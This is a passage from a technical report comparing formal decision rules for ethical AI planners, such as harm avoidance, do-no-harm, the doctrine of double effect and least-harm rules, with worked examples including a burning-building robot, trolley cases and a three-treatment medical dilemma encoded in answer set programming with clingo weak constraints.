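If the total risk and the highest risk have equal weight, path 1 scores 0.11 and path 2 scores 0.12, so the car takes path 1. If the highest risk counts three times as much as the total, the scores are 0.21 and 0.20, and the car takes path 2, which moves some of the danger from the cyclist to its passenger. According to Wang, engineers normally set the weights in such planners by trying them in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear the risk.

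## Choosing the rule that selects an action

The vehicle planner in the last example chooses the path with the lowest weighted total. A programmer could keep the planner's predictions and harm estimates, change only the rule that chooses the path, and get a different action.

The table gives six such rules. Here p is the plan the agent is judging, and q stands for each available plan in turn. The number g(p) measures how good the situation is when p ends, and g(start) measures how good it is before the agent acts. H(p) is the set of harms present when p ends. It divides into new(p), the harms that were absent at the start, and old(p), the harms that were already there. The term worst(p) is the rank of the most serious harm in H(p), and A ⊆ B means everything in A is also in B.

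| Rule | It permits p if | Formula | Compares plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total good | no plan ends better | g(p) ≥ g(q) for every q | yes |
| Benefits exceed costs | the situation ends better than it began | g(p) > g(start) | no |
| Worst-consequence rule | no plan has a milder worst harm | worst(p) ≤ worst(q) for every q | yes |
| No new harm | every plan leads to the harms that p adds | new(p) ⊆ H(q) for every q | yes |
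| Remove harm | every plan leaves the harms that p leaves | old(p) ⊆ H(q) for every q | yes |
| Harm avoidance | every plan ends with all the harms that p ends with | H(p) ⊆ H(q) for every q | yes |

Limarga and colleagues formalised all of these except the worst-consequence rule, which Berreby and colleagues included in a 2017 program under the name "least bad". The worst-consequence rule needs only the ranks of the harms, so renumbering them without changing their order cannot change which actions it selects. However, it ignores how many harms a plan causes, so a plan that breaks one bone ties with a plan that breaks twenty.

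Limarga and colleagues call the "benefits exceed costs" rule "hedonism", although philosophers normally use that word for the view that only pleasure is good in itself. This rule is the only one in the table that evaluates each plan independently. Under the other five, a permitted plan can become impermissible when a better one becomes available. Suppose every route out of a building takes the staff through smoke. Harm avoidance permits all the routes, since the smoke is unavoidable. If the robot then finds a clear staircase, harm avoidance no longer permits the smoky routes.

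Another way to judge plans one at a time is to accept any outcome that is good enough, which philosophers call *satisficing*. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, give the agent a threshold for each of its values. If the thresholds are 1 for privacy and 2 for law enforcement, a result that scores 1 on privacy and 3 on law enforcement is acceptable, but one that scores 2 on privacy and 1 on law enforcement is not, because a surplus on one value cannot make up for a shortfall on another. The framework does not yet choose between two actions that both meet every threshold.

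### The burning building under each rule

The robot in the burning building has three actions: evacuate, extinguish, and call the fire department. If it uses each at most once, it can form fifteen plans, five beginning with each action. Nobody is hurt at the start, and only the plans that begin with evacuation prevent injuries. Only the plans that begin with extinguishing prevent avoidable damage.

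Limarga and colleagues applied the three harm-based rules with safety first (only injury counts as a harm), with the building first (only fire damage counts), and with both counting equally:

| Rule | Safety first | Building first | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new harm | the 5 plans that begin with evacuation | all plans | the 5 plans that begin with evacuation |
| Remove harm | all plans | the 5 plans that begin with extinguishing | the 5 plans that begin with extinguishing |
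| Harm avoidance | the 5 plans that begin with evacuation | the 5 plans that begin with extinguishing | none |

If only injury counts as harm, "remove harm" permits every action because nobody is injured at the start. If only the fire counts, "no new harm" permits every action because the building is already burning. If both count, "no new harm" sends the robot to the staff, because their injuries would be new, and lets it leave the fire burning, because the fire had already started. "Remove harm" sends the robot to the fire and does not count the injuries that follow.

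Every harm is either new or old, so harm avoidance permits a plan exactly when both of the other rules do. In the last column, no plan satisfies both of those rules, because a plan cannot begin with both actions.

The rules that use scores select different plans. If g counts uninjured employees, "greatest total good" permits the five plans that begin with evacuation, including the one that only evacuates. Limarga and colleagues then combined a penalty for injuries with a reward for putting out the fire, and four plans tied: evacuate then extinguish, and extinguish then evacuate, each with or without a final call. The two that extinguish first let employees get hurt. Scoring safety first and the fire second, as described earlier, rules them out.

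The rule "benefits exceed costs" permits no plan under any of these scores, because it compares each plan with the moment when the fire had just started, and no plan improves on that moment. If the rule compared each plan with doing nothing, the plans that begin with evacuation would pass on the safety score, because staff get injured if nobody evacuates them.

### Tests of consistency

Limarga and colleagues compared the rules more generally using seven tests from social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions. Most of the tests concern how changing the list of available plans affects a rule's results.

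| Test | Requirement | Greatest total good | Benefits exceed costs | The three harm-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency preservation | If there are any plans, the rule permits at least one | pass | fail | fail |
| Iteration | Applying the rule again to the permitted plans removes none of them | pass | pass | pass |
| Cut | Deleting rejected plans never makes a permitted plan impermissible | pass | pass | pass |
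| Aizerman | Deleting rejected plans never makes another rejected plan permissible | pass | pass | fail |
| Chernoff | A permitted plan stays permissible on any shorter list that includes it | pass | pass | pass |
| Sen | If the rule permits some plan on both of two lists, whatever it permits on their overlap is permissible on both | pass | pass | pass |
| Arrow (independence of irrelevant alternatives) | If a shorter list keeps any permitted plans, the rule permits exactly those | pass | pass | pass |

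The worst-consequence rule was not part of this comparison, but it passes all seven tests for the same reason as "greatest total good". Both rules choose the plan with the best value on a single scale, and any finite list of plans has a best value. Limited aggregation fails the Cut test because the rescue robot in the previous section switched from arms to headaches when a rejected option disappeared.

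The harm-based rules can fail the Aizerman test only when they permit no plan. If they permit at least one, the Arrow test guarantees that deleting rejected plans changes no other verdict. Harm avoidance fails, for example, when the fire robot has just two plans, to evacuate or to extinguish, and both harms count. The rule rejects both plans, so the robot does nothing. If the robot's extinguisher turns out to be empty, evacuation is the only plan left, the damage becomes unavoidable, and the rule permits evacuation.

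Limarga and colleagues also checked eight properties drawn from ethics:

- All five rules satisfy consequential equivalence, so they treat plans with the same end state alike.
- The two rules that use scores satisfy aggregationism: if a plan passes, so does any available plan with at least as high a score.
- Only "greatest total good" guarantees maximal welfare.
- Only "benefits exceed costs" guarantees an improvement on the start, and only its verdicts are independent of the other plans available.
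- The three harm-based rules satisfy harmlessness: if a plan passes, so does any available plan with no harms beyond those of the first.
- "No new harm" satisfies positive responsibility, because its verdict depends only on what a plan newly brings about. "Remove harm" satisfies negative responsibility, because its verdict depends only on what a plan leaves as it was. Harm avoidance satisfies neither, because it looks at both.

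### When a rule permits nothing

Limarga and colleagues describe an ethical dilemma as a case in which every plan violates the principle, so they treat an empty answer as a correct result rather than an error. That is good enough for a program that reviews plans for someone else, but a robot in a burning building will do something, even if it only stands still. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) raises the same difficulty for the plain rule "do no harm", which gives no clear guidance when harm is inevitable.

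One remedy is to minimise total harm whenever harm avoidance permits no action. If injury has a weight of 3 and damage a weight of 1, plans that begin with evacuation score 1, those that begin with extinguishing score 3, and those that begin with the phone call score 4 because they lead to both harms. The robot therefore evacuates the staff.

With this remedy, the harm avoidance rule no longer affects the choice. If the rule permits a plan, every other plan has all of that plan's harms. The permitted plan therefore has the lowest total under any positive weights, and a program that always minimised the total would choose it anyway. The rule is still useful because it identifies the cases in which the choice does not depend on the weights, so the programmer has to defend the weights only in the other cases.

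A programmer who does not want to use weights can have the robot reject a plan only when another plan causes some but not all of the same harms and no additional ones. This is Sen's maximisation again, and it always leaves at least one plan. In the burning building, it removes the five plans that begin with the call and keeps the other ten, so the robot still needs some way to rank injury against damage.

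The programmer can also apply harm avoidance in stages, first to injury and then, among the remaining plans, to damage. If each stage has only one possible harm, at least one plan always remains. The deadlock returns if a stage has several possible harms, such as "Ann is injured" and "Bob is injured" when the robot can reach only one of them in time. Counting the harms at each stage, as in the lexicographic orders described earlier, solves this.

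Finally, the agent can hand over control. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends putting moral requirements in lexicographic order, with a plan for what happens when the system stops. A pilot can take over from an autopilot, and a system with no human operator can enter a fail-safe state. The robot in the burning building has no fail-safe state, because the staff get hurt if it shuts down.

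### Do-no-harm for whole plans

The do-no-harm rule in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) avoids the deadlock by comparing a plan only with versions of itself that leave out some or all of its actions. It permits a plan if every harm present at the end would still be there no matter which action or actions were left out. To test this, the program replaces the omitted actions with empty ones and skips any later action that has become impossible. A plan of doing nothing has no actions to leave out, so it always passes.

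Another rule, called "Asimovian", permits a plan only if no alternative plan avoids any of the harms at its end. This rule is the same as harm avoidance, and it is stricter than do-no-harm because the alternatives include the trimmed versions of the plan.

To compare the rules, Lindner and colleagues model the trolley problem and the version in which the agent can push a man off a bridge. They assign a value of 5 if the five people live and −5 if they die, and 1 or −1 for the one person. Pulling the lever and pushing the man each total 4, and doing nothing totals −4.

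| Rule | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total good | permitted | permitted | rejected |
| Do-no-harm | rejected | rejected | permitted |
| Asimovian | rejected | rejected | rejected |

Do-no-harm therefore always leaves the agent an option, but that option may be to let five people die. Like the definitions of harm relative to a default action, the rule treats inaction as the baseline and never prohibits it. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) states the rule more briefly, using a predicate for "caused". The plan must not cause any bad fact that holds when it ends.

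Judging a plan's actions one at a time can give a different result from judging the whole plan. Under "greatest total good", an agent may need to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. If a plan's first action lowers the score from 0 to −2 and the second raises the score to 5, an agent that judged only the first action would never start.

The verdicts on harm can differ in either direction. Suppose a cleaning robot mops the same corridor twice and leaves it dangerously wet. The floor would still be wet if we left out either pass, so neither action makes a difference by itself. But the plan as a whole fails do-no-harm, because the floor would be dry if we left out both. This is the two-factories problem with one agent responsible for both causes.

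Suppose another robot blocks a fire exit with a trolley while it fetches something, then moves the trolley away. The first action by itself leaves the exit blocked, but the whole plan passes because the rule applies only to harms present at the end. A programmer who wants temporary harms to count can add a fact such as "the exit has been blocked", which stays true after the trolley is moved.

If the exit starts out blocked and the robot clears it, then blocks it again, the plan fails, because the exit would have stayed clear without the last action. An earlier rule by Weld and Etzioni (1994) would accept this plan, since it allows a harm at the end that was already there at the start.

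These refinements make checking harder. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ selections of actions to leave out or keep, which is 1,024 for ten actions and over a billion for thirty. Lindner and colleagues prove that no shortcut is likely to work in every case:

| Rule | Difficulty of checking one plan |
|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means; double effect (see below) | co-NP-complete |
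| Greatest total good; Asimovian | PSPACE-complete |

A problem in co-NP has short proofs for the answer "no". For do-no-harm, a single selection of actions whose omission removes a harm is enough to prove that a plan fails. Proving that a plan passes requires ruling out every such selection, and no known method does this quickly in all cases. The two PSPACE-complete rules also require a search through outcomes that other plans could reach, which makes checking them as hard as planning itself. These are all worst-case results, and a program can check all eight versions of a plan with three actions.

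Checking a finished plan is also a different task from finding one that passes. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at the University of Freiburg, evaluates several ways to generate plans that satisfy the do-no-harm principle. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) presents an algorithm that plans under several moral theories when outcomes are uncertain, and tests it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

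### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The main objection to all these rules is that they ignore how a harm comes about. Pulling the lever and pushing the man have the same score, and do-no-harm treats them the same way, yet many people would pull the lever and refuse to push the man. Berreby and colleagues' trolley program, described earlier, uses the doctrine of double effect to distinguish the two cases, since a death is a means only in the push.

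Some evidence suggests that people judge by the doctrine of double effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, cite experiments by Hauser and colleagues in which participants' choices followed the doctrine whatever their background or ethical views. They also cite a study by Malle and colleagues, which found that people judge such cases differently when the agent is a robot. A rule based on what people expect of each other may therefore be a poor match for what they expect of a machine.

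Lindner and colleagues extend the doctrine to whole plans. Their version permits a plan if it meets five conditions:

1. None of its actions is bad in itself.
2. At least one of the agent's goals is good.
3. None of the agent's goals is bad.
4. No harm present at the end is a means to a goal.
5. The final outcome has a positive total value.

Pulling the lever meets all five conditions. Pushing the man fails conditions 1 and 4. It fails condition 1 only because the modellers gave the action "push" a value of −1. If they had made the action neutral, pushing would still fail condition 4.

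Condition 5 requires a good outcome, but not the best one available. Suppose we add a brake that stops the trolley without hurting anyone. Pulling the lever still meets every condition, although it kills someone unnecessarily. A programmer who wants the least harmful action must therefore apply a least-harm rule to the plans that pass. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a further condition that would help: the agent may take a harmful action only if it is unavoidable and the agent would rather not take it. They left this condition out of their program because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

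The doctrine also needs a test for when one thing is a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the harm, and check whether the good result still follows. The switch still saves the others if the person on the side track is removed, but nothing stops the trolley if the man on the bridge is removed. They admit that the test is less intuitive when the two events share an object. For example, a window cannot break if we remove both it and the bat that hits it, but that is little evidence of whether one event is a means to the other.

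They suggested a simpler test for planning programs, which counts a fact as a means to a later result if some action in the plan needs that fact and a later action produces the result. An earlier version of Lindner and colleagues' paper gives a counterexample in which a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets her tea later, so the test wrongly counts Bob's wish for tea as a means to Alice having hers.

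Lindner and colleagues instead delete the effect and run the plan again. If the announcement no longer makes Bob want tea, Alice still gets hers, so Bob's wish was a means only to his own cup. A result can also have two sufficient causes, as when a lamp and a candle both light a room. Deleting the light from only one of them leaves the room lit, so the program has to try deleting the effect from every combination of actions. This makes checking for harmful means as hard as checking do-no-harm.

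In small cases the computation takes little time. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated a switch and a push, each of which saves two people and kills one. Each case needed fewer than forty formulas, and no simulation took more than 1.2 seconds. Checking the condition on means then took 0.49 seconds for the switch, which satisfied it, and 0.055 seconds for the push, which did not.

Intentions are harder to handle. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. The cars have the same options and utilities, and both hit the dog, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. Under the doctrine, the first car's action is permissible and the second's is not. That may be a sensible way to judge the two cars, but as a rule for choosing actions it would forbid the second car from taking the less harmful option.

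The example also implies that checking a system against the doctrine requires knowing what the system intends. A planner has explicit goals, so its intentions are easy to read. If only a system's inputs and outputs are visible, it cannot be checked, and asking it about its intentions means relying on its honesty.

Some philosophers think the ban on harmful means is too strict. In one trolley case, the side track loops back towards the group on the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. Most philosophers permit turning the trolley here, even though hitting that person is a means to saving the others. Kamm's *doctrine of triple effect* permits such an action if the agent does not intend the harm, so reaching a verdict depends even more on access to the agent's intentions.

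Surgery is a more ordinary problem, because a surgeon cuts a willing patient to save them, and if the wound counts as a harm, it is a harmful means. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) argues that current approaches must either forbid surgery or have someone add an exception for it. Under the conditions that Lindner and colleagues set, only harms present at the end of a plan count, so a plan that ends in the operating theatre fails condition 4, while one that continues until the wound has healed can pass. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* avoids the problem by testing whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone acted the same way. Surgery passes this test because cutting willing patients would still save them.

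Developers can use the doctrine of double effect alongside other rules. *Felix Lindner Publications*, a list of papers with abstracts, describes HERA, a 2017 software library that can assess the same situation by utilitarianism, double effect, and a rule based on Pareto comparisons. A robot called IMMANUEL uses HERA to explain its decisions to people. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) puts the doctrine into a constitution for a deontological AI agent. The constitution forbids harm that the agent intends as a means or an end, but may permit harm that is a foreseen side effect.

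A ranking of harms can include a similar distinction. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make a series of decisions, includes an ordering that puts avoiding personal harm to humans first, then minimising the number of humans harmed, then harms to animals and machines. If "personal" harm means direct harm, an agent with this ordering would pull the lever but would not push the man. If every available action involved personal harm, the agent could still compare how many people each one hurts.

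## Writing the rules in answer set programming

Programmers can write a decision rule in ASP in two ways. They can write rules from which the solver derives a verdict on each action, such as "permitted" or "impermissible", or they can assign a weight to each harm and have the solver find the action with the lowest total weight. Ganascia and his colleagues in Paris wrote verdict rules, while later programs for norms and penalties use weights.

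### A lie to save a friend

Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, programmed an eighteenth-century dispute about whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where you are hiding a friend. Kant held that you must tell the truth. Benjamin Constant replied that morality has many principles, and that a more specific one can override the general duty to tell the truth.

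Ganascia wrote a program for Kant, one for Constant and one for Aristotle, whose ethics he reduces to choosing the least unjust action. The Aristotelian program is a least-harm rule. The programmer supplies `consequence(A,C)`, which means that action A leads to C, and `worse(C,D)`, which means that C is worse than D. Every action also counts as a consequence of itself, so a lie can be bad even if nothing follows from it. The program works out the worst consequence of each action and then applies two rules, shown here in clingo's notation with shorter names:

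```
just(A)   :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(D,C), not unjust(A).
unjust(A) :- worst(A,C), worst(B,D), worse(C,D), not just(A).
```

The first line makes an action just if some other action has a worse worst consequence, unless the program has derived that the action is unjust. The second line makes an action unjust if some other action has a less harmful worst consequence, unless the program has derived that the action is just. Another rule lets the speaker choose any action that answers the question and is not unjust, and a constraint rules out giving two answers at once.

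Suppose the programmer states that lying and murder are both bad but does not rank them. In Ganascia's code, each is then worse than the other, so both lines apply to both answers. Each line has "not" before the other's conclusion, as in "open if not closed" and "closed if not open". Half of the answer sets contain the truth, which gets the friend killed, and half contain the lie. If the programmer adds that a lie is better than a murder, only the lie remains. Ganascia acknowledges that nothing in the program justifies this preference, so the programmer has to state it.

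The two lines can also go wrong when the ranking is complete. In a case that the paper doesn't discuss, a third answer would get the friend's whole family killed, and the list of actions includes eating, which is harmless but doesn't answer the question. The solver may then count the truth as just because the third answer is worse, while it may count the lie as unjust because eating is better. In one answer set, the speaker therefore tells the truth and betrays the friend, although the lie was available and ranked better.

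Kant's program has no `worse` predicate. It tests whether everyone could adopt the speaker's principle, and rejects a right to lie because nobody could then trust anyone. Constant's program requires the truth unless the questioner does not deserve it, which is the case if the worst consequence of telling the truth is worse than a lie. This program always recommends the lie, and Ganascia points out that nobody had to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend. However, the exception only checks whether murder is worse than lying, not the reverse, so the programmer has built the preference into the form of the rule.

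### From events to weights

A decade later, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divided the program into four models. The action model computes what happens, the causal model links events to their consequences, the model of the Good evaluates those consequences, and the model of the Right decides which actions are permissible. They objected to writing "this action is an intentional killing" directly into the description of an action, because each new scenario then needs a new program. With separate models, a programmer can replace one and keep the rest.

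Their example is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a disease that is very hard to live with. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Of Gamma's 50 cures, 30 depend on organs from the 30 patients who die.

The action model uses the event calculus and gives each treatment its own simulation, so that one answer set contains the results of all three. For Gamma, it computes the following:

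1. At time 0 the doctor gives Gamma. This makes three fluents true: 20 patients respond well, 30 respond badly and 20 do not respond.
2. At time 1 these fluents trigger three automatic events, in which 20 patients recover, 30 die and 20 stay as they were. The deaths make a new fluent true, that 30 more patients respond well.
3. At time 2 this fluent triggers the remaining 30 cures.

The programmer declares that these fluents last for only one time point. If they persisted, they would trigger the same deaths and cures again at every later step.

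The causal model then applies much the same linking rules as the 2015 trolley program. It derives that giving Gamma leads to the 30 deaths, and that the deaths lead to 30 of the cures. For Alpha and Beta, it derives cures and deaths with no link between them.

Berreby and colleagues give the programmer two ways to define the Good. The first uses values. An event is good if it displays a value, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral otherwise. The doctor's only value is helpfulness, so curing a patient is good, killing one is bad, and leaving one unchanged is neutral. The second uses rights. An event that involves people is bad if it violates a right and good otherwise, so it is never neutral.

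Each good or bad aspect of an event then gets a number:

people affected × weight of their group × weight of the value or right

An event's weight is the sum of these numbers for its good aspects minus the sum for its bad aspects. For example, an event that violates a right of five children weighs −30 if children have a group weight of 2 and the right has a weight of 3. In the medical example, all group and value weights are 1, so under the values definition Alpha's cures weigh 15 and its deaths weigh −20.

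Berreby and colleagues do not specify the scale, but suggest that a programmer could give more weight to the values people prefer. However, many sets of weights fit the same preferences, and they can produce different totals, as with the numbers for bruises and fractures.

### The worst-consequence rule, line by line

Without the arguments for simulations and times, and with some names changed, the worst-consequence rule takes five lines. Here `cons(A,E)` means that E is a consequence of action A:

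```
worse(E,F)      :- weight(E,N), weight(F,M), N < M.
milder(A,E)     :- cons(A,E), cons(A,F), worse(F,E), not worse(E,F).
worst(A,E)      :- cons(A,E), event(E), not milder(A,E).
impermissible(A) :- worst(A,E), worst(B,F), worse(E,F), A != B.
permitted(A)    :- act(A), not impermissible(A).
```

Line 1 compares events by weight. Alpha's 20 deaths are worse than its 15 cures because −20 is less than 15.

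Line 2 marks every consequence that is milder than another consequence of the same action. For Alpha, it marks the cures and the unchanged patients. The last condition, `not worse(E,F)`, has no effect when each event has a single weight, since two numbers cannot each be lower than the other. It matters if a programmer writes `worse` by hand and makes each of two events worse than the other, as in the lying program.

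Line 3 keeps the events that line 2 did not mark. ASP programmers often find a maximum or minimum by deriving everything that falls short of it and keeping the rest. The condition `event(E)` excludes fluents, which the causal model also lists as consequences but which have no weight. The worst consequences are −20 for Alpha, −25 for Beta and −30 for Gamma.

Line 4 rejects an action if its worst consequence is worse than another action's worst consequence. This removes Beta and Gamma. Line 5 permits whatever line 4 did not reject, so Alpha is the only permissible treatment.

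Unlike Ganascia's pair of rules, these lines never leave the solver a choice between two verdicts, because `permitted` depends on `impermissible` but not the other way round. However, default negation creates a weakness. If the programmer adds an action and forgets to state its effects, the action has no worst consequence, so line 4 can't reject it and line 5 permits it.

### What each rule permits

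Berreby and colleagues programmed eight rules and applied them to the treatments, first with helpfulness as the Good and then with the right to life:

| Rule | Permitted, by helpfulness | Permitted, by right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing with only bad effects | all | all |
| Worst-consequence rule | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | all |
| Greatest total good | Gamma | Alpha |
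| Rule utilitarianism | all | all |
| Code of conduct: no killing | none | none |
| Kant: never treat people only as means | none | none |
| Doctrine of double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

The totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma when good is measured by helpfulness, so "greatest total good" permits only Gamma. When good is measured by the right to life, an unchanged patient counts as good because nobody has violated that patient's right. The totals become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so the same rule permits only Alpha.

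The right-to-life totals depend only on how many people die, not on how many are cured. Everyone who survives counts 1 and everyone who dies counts −1, so each total is 100 minus twice the number of deaths. A treatment that cured nobody and killed 19 people would score 62 and beat all three. A programmer who replaced helpfulness with the right to life, meaning only to add some respect for rights, would also remove cures, the purpose of the treatment, from the calculation.

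In the code, the Kantian rule makes an action impermissible if it leads to any event that involves people and is not the action's aim. The doctor's aim is to cure, so a treatment breaks the rule if any patient stays ill, just as it does if a patient dies. A harmless drug that cured 99 people and did nothing for the hundredth would be impermissible.

Rule utilitarianism permits all three treatments because they fall under one rule, "give uncertain cures", and their helpfulness totals add up to 20. Alpha therefore passes although it kills more people than it cures.

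The doctrine of double effect, applied with helpfulness, rules out Gamma because the deaths are a means to 30 of the cures, and Alpha because its total is negative. But the printed code would not rule out Alpha. The rule about totals has the label `benCosts`, while the double-effect rule refers to `benefitsCosts`. A solver treats these as different constants, so it would never derive the second, and "not impermissible" would hold for Alpha. A misspelled name in a prohibition can thus permit the action without any warning. Alpha is impermissible in the published results, so the program that produced them presumably used matching names.

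The Paris group kept the modular design in its later work. Sarmiento and colleagues present their program for causes with more than one sufficient set as part of ACE (action, causality and ethics), a supervisor that continues the 2017 framework.

### Three variations on the medical example

The following three variations are this report's own checks and do not appear in the 2017 paper. They change how the programmer describes the case, or the weight of a death, but not the three treatments.

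The code groups all the deaths from a treatment into one event, such as `kill(20)`. If the programmer instead wrote a separate event for each patient, with a weight of −1 for each death, the worst consequence of every treatment would be a single death, and the worst-consequence rule would permit all three treatments. The rule preferred Alpha only because grouping the deaths made the weight of each event depend on how many patients died.

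Suppose the doctor may also leave all 100 patients untreated. This outcome weighs 0 by helpfulness, which is better than −20, so the worst-consequence rule permits only that option. Gamma is still the choice under "greatest total good", by 20 to 0. When outcomes are weighed by the right to life, 100 unchanged patients weigh 100, and under both rules the doctor should treat no one.

*Heavier deaths.* The original example counts one death as exactly as bad as one cure is good. If a death counts d times as much, the totals by helpfulness are 15 − 20d for Alpha, 30 − 25d for Beta and 50 − 30d for Gamma:

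| Weight of a death | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 5 | 20 | Gamma |
| 3 | −45 | −45 | −40 | Gamma |
| 3.5 | −55 | −57.5 | −55 | Alpha and Gamma |
| 4 | −65 | −70 | −70 | Alpha |

The choice switches from Gamma to Alpha when a death counts more than 3.5. The agent never chooses Beta, because Beta beats Alpha only if a death counts less than 3 and beats Gamma only if a death counts more than 4.

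The choice depends on the list of options as well as on the weight given to a death. If treating no one is also an option, "greatest total good" never switches to Alpha. Once a death counts more than five thirds as much as a cure, all three totals are negative, and the rule switches from Gamma directly to no treatment.

### Weak constraints

An ordinary constraint in ASP removes every answer set that breaks it. For example, `:- give(gamma).` removes all answer sets in which the doctor gives Gamma. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) proposes using such constraints to represent obligations and prohibitions. In the medical example, however, an ordinary constraint against killing would leave no answer set, because every treatment kills someone.

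A weak constraint has a cost instead. Its form is `:~ conditions. [weight@level, labels]`, and an answer set that meets the conditions pays the weight at that level. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (2019) includes weak constraints in the standard language that solvers have used in ASP competitions since 2013. The following program for clingo applies them to the three treatments:

```
outcome(alpha,15,20).
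outcome(beta,30,25).
outcome(gamma,50,30).
1 { give(T) : outcome(T,_,_) } 1.
:~ give(T), outcome(T,C,D). [D@2,deaths]
:~ give(T), outcome(T,C,D). [-C@1,cures]
#show give/1.
```

The first three lines record how many patients each treatment cures and kills. Line 4 is a choice rule that requires exactly one treatment to be given, so there are three candidate answer sets. Line 5 adds the number of deaths to the penalty at level 2. Line 6 subtracts the number of cures from the penalty at level 1, so more cures mean a lower penalty. The last line makes clingo print only the treatment.

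The solver compares candidates at the highest level first. *CNL2ASP* (2023), which presents a tool for translating restricted English into ASP, defines one answer set as dominating another if it has a lower total penalty at some level and the two have equal penalties at every higher level. An answer set is optimal if no other dominates it. This lexicographic order needs no limit on the number of harms, unlike the weights of 1, 11, 121 and 1,331 for the hospital robot.

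Here Alpha has the fewest deaths, so clingo prints `give(alpha)` with costs of 20 and −15. Small edits change the result:

| Edit | Deciding costs of Alpha, Beta, Gamma | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 25, 30 | Alpha |
| Swap the two levels | −15, −30, −50 | Gamma |
| Put both constraints at level 1 | 5, −5, −20 | Gamma |
| Put both at level 1, with `4*D` for deaths | 65, 70, 70 | Alpha |
| Add `outcome(none,0,0).` | 20, 25, 30, and 0 for no treatment | no treatment |

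The weights must be whole numbers, so to count a death as 3.5 cures, the programmer can write `7*D` and `-2*C` at the same level. This gives 110, 115 and 110. Alpha and Gamma tie, but by default clingo stops after it has proved one of them optimal, and a programmer who sees a single treatment may think it is the only best one. The option `--opt-mode=optN 0` makes clingo list every optimal answer set.

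### Labels that make harms count

The labels at the end of a weak constraint determine whether the solver counts two harms or one. Suppose the programmer describes each death separately and replaces line 5 of the program with these two lines:

```
dies(1..D) :- give(T), outcome(T,C,D).
:~ dies(P). [1@2,P]
```

The first line creates a numbered death for each patient who dies. The second adds a penalty of 1 for each death, so Alpha's total is 20, Beta's 25 and Gamma's 30, as before. If the programmer leaves out the label `P` and writes `[1@2]`, every treatment gets a penalty of 1. The three then tie at level 2, so the program chooses between them by their cures and picks Gamma, which kills 30 people.

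*Technical Report* (2018), on using ASP to reconcile conflicting annotations of texts, defines how the solver totals the charges. The solver collects the charges and their labels in a set, then adds up the weights. A set contains identical entries only once, so 30 charges of `1@2` without labels count as one.

The 2017 framework has a similar weakness in its code for rule utilitarianism. The code records each action's total under a rule, but not which action the total belongs to. Suppose Alpha and Beta each had a total of −15 and Gamma had 20. The true sum is −10, so the rule should forbid all three. The program would record −15 only once, reach a sum of 5 and permit them.

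Weak constraints also make the reasons for a result harder to see than verdict rules do. A reader of the 2017 program can see that Beta is impermissible under a named principle and follow the rules back to its 25 deaths. Clingo's standard output for the short program shows only the chosen treatment and its costs, so a programmer who wants reasons has to write extra rules to derive them.

### Levels for norms and weights for trade-offs

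*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) develops a method for translating norms into weak constraints, starting from old puzzles about duty. In one, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. In standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, two conflicting duties make everything obligatory. The method puts the duty to the child at level 3 and the duty to the friend at level 2, and in the only optimal answer set the parent helps the child.

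Another puzzle concerns duties that arise only when someone breaks another duty. Suppose a cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence still breaks the first rule, though it is the least bad way to have a fence. Programming this as an exception, "no fence unless it is white", would wrongly make a white fence acceptable. Similarly, an agent that has injured someone should call for help, but calling for help does not make the injury permissible. Hatschka and colleagues therefore use a separate weak constraint for such duties and leave the original prohibition in place.

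The method uses levels when one obligation always outranks another, and weights when several lesser obligations may together equal or outweigh a greater one. For example, if three equally important obligations together matter as much as a fourth, each of the three gets a weight of 1 and the fourth a weight of 3, all at the same level.

To assign levels, the programmer lists which obligations outrank which. Obligations that outrank nothing go to level 2. The programmer removes them from the list, puts the obligations that now outrank nothing at level 3, and continues in the same way. Level 1 holds constraints that penalize solutions containing obligations or prohibitions that nobody stated.

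This procedure also ranks obligations that nobody compared. Suppose a hospital's staff agree that privacy outranks punctuality, that punctuality outranks tidiness, and that safety outranks quiet. The procedure puts tidiness and quiet at level 2, punctuality and safety at level 3, and privacy at level 4. Privacy then outranks safety only because the staff placed more obligations below it. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all obligations comparable, and that some systems of norms may require options that can't be compared.

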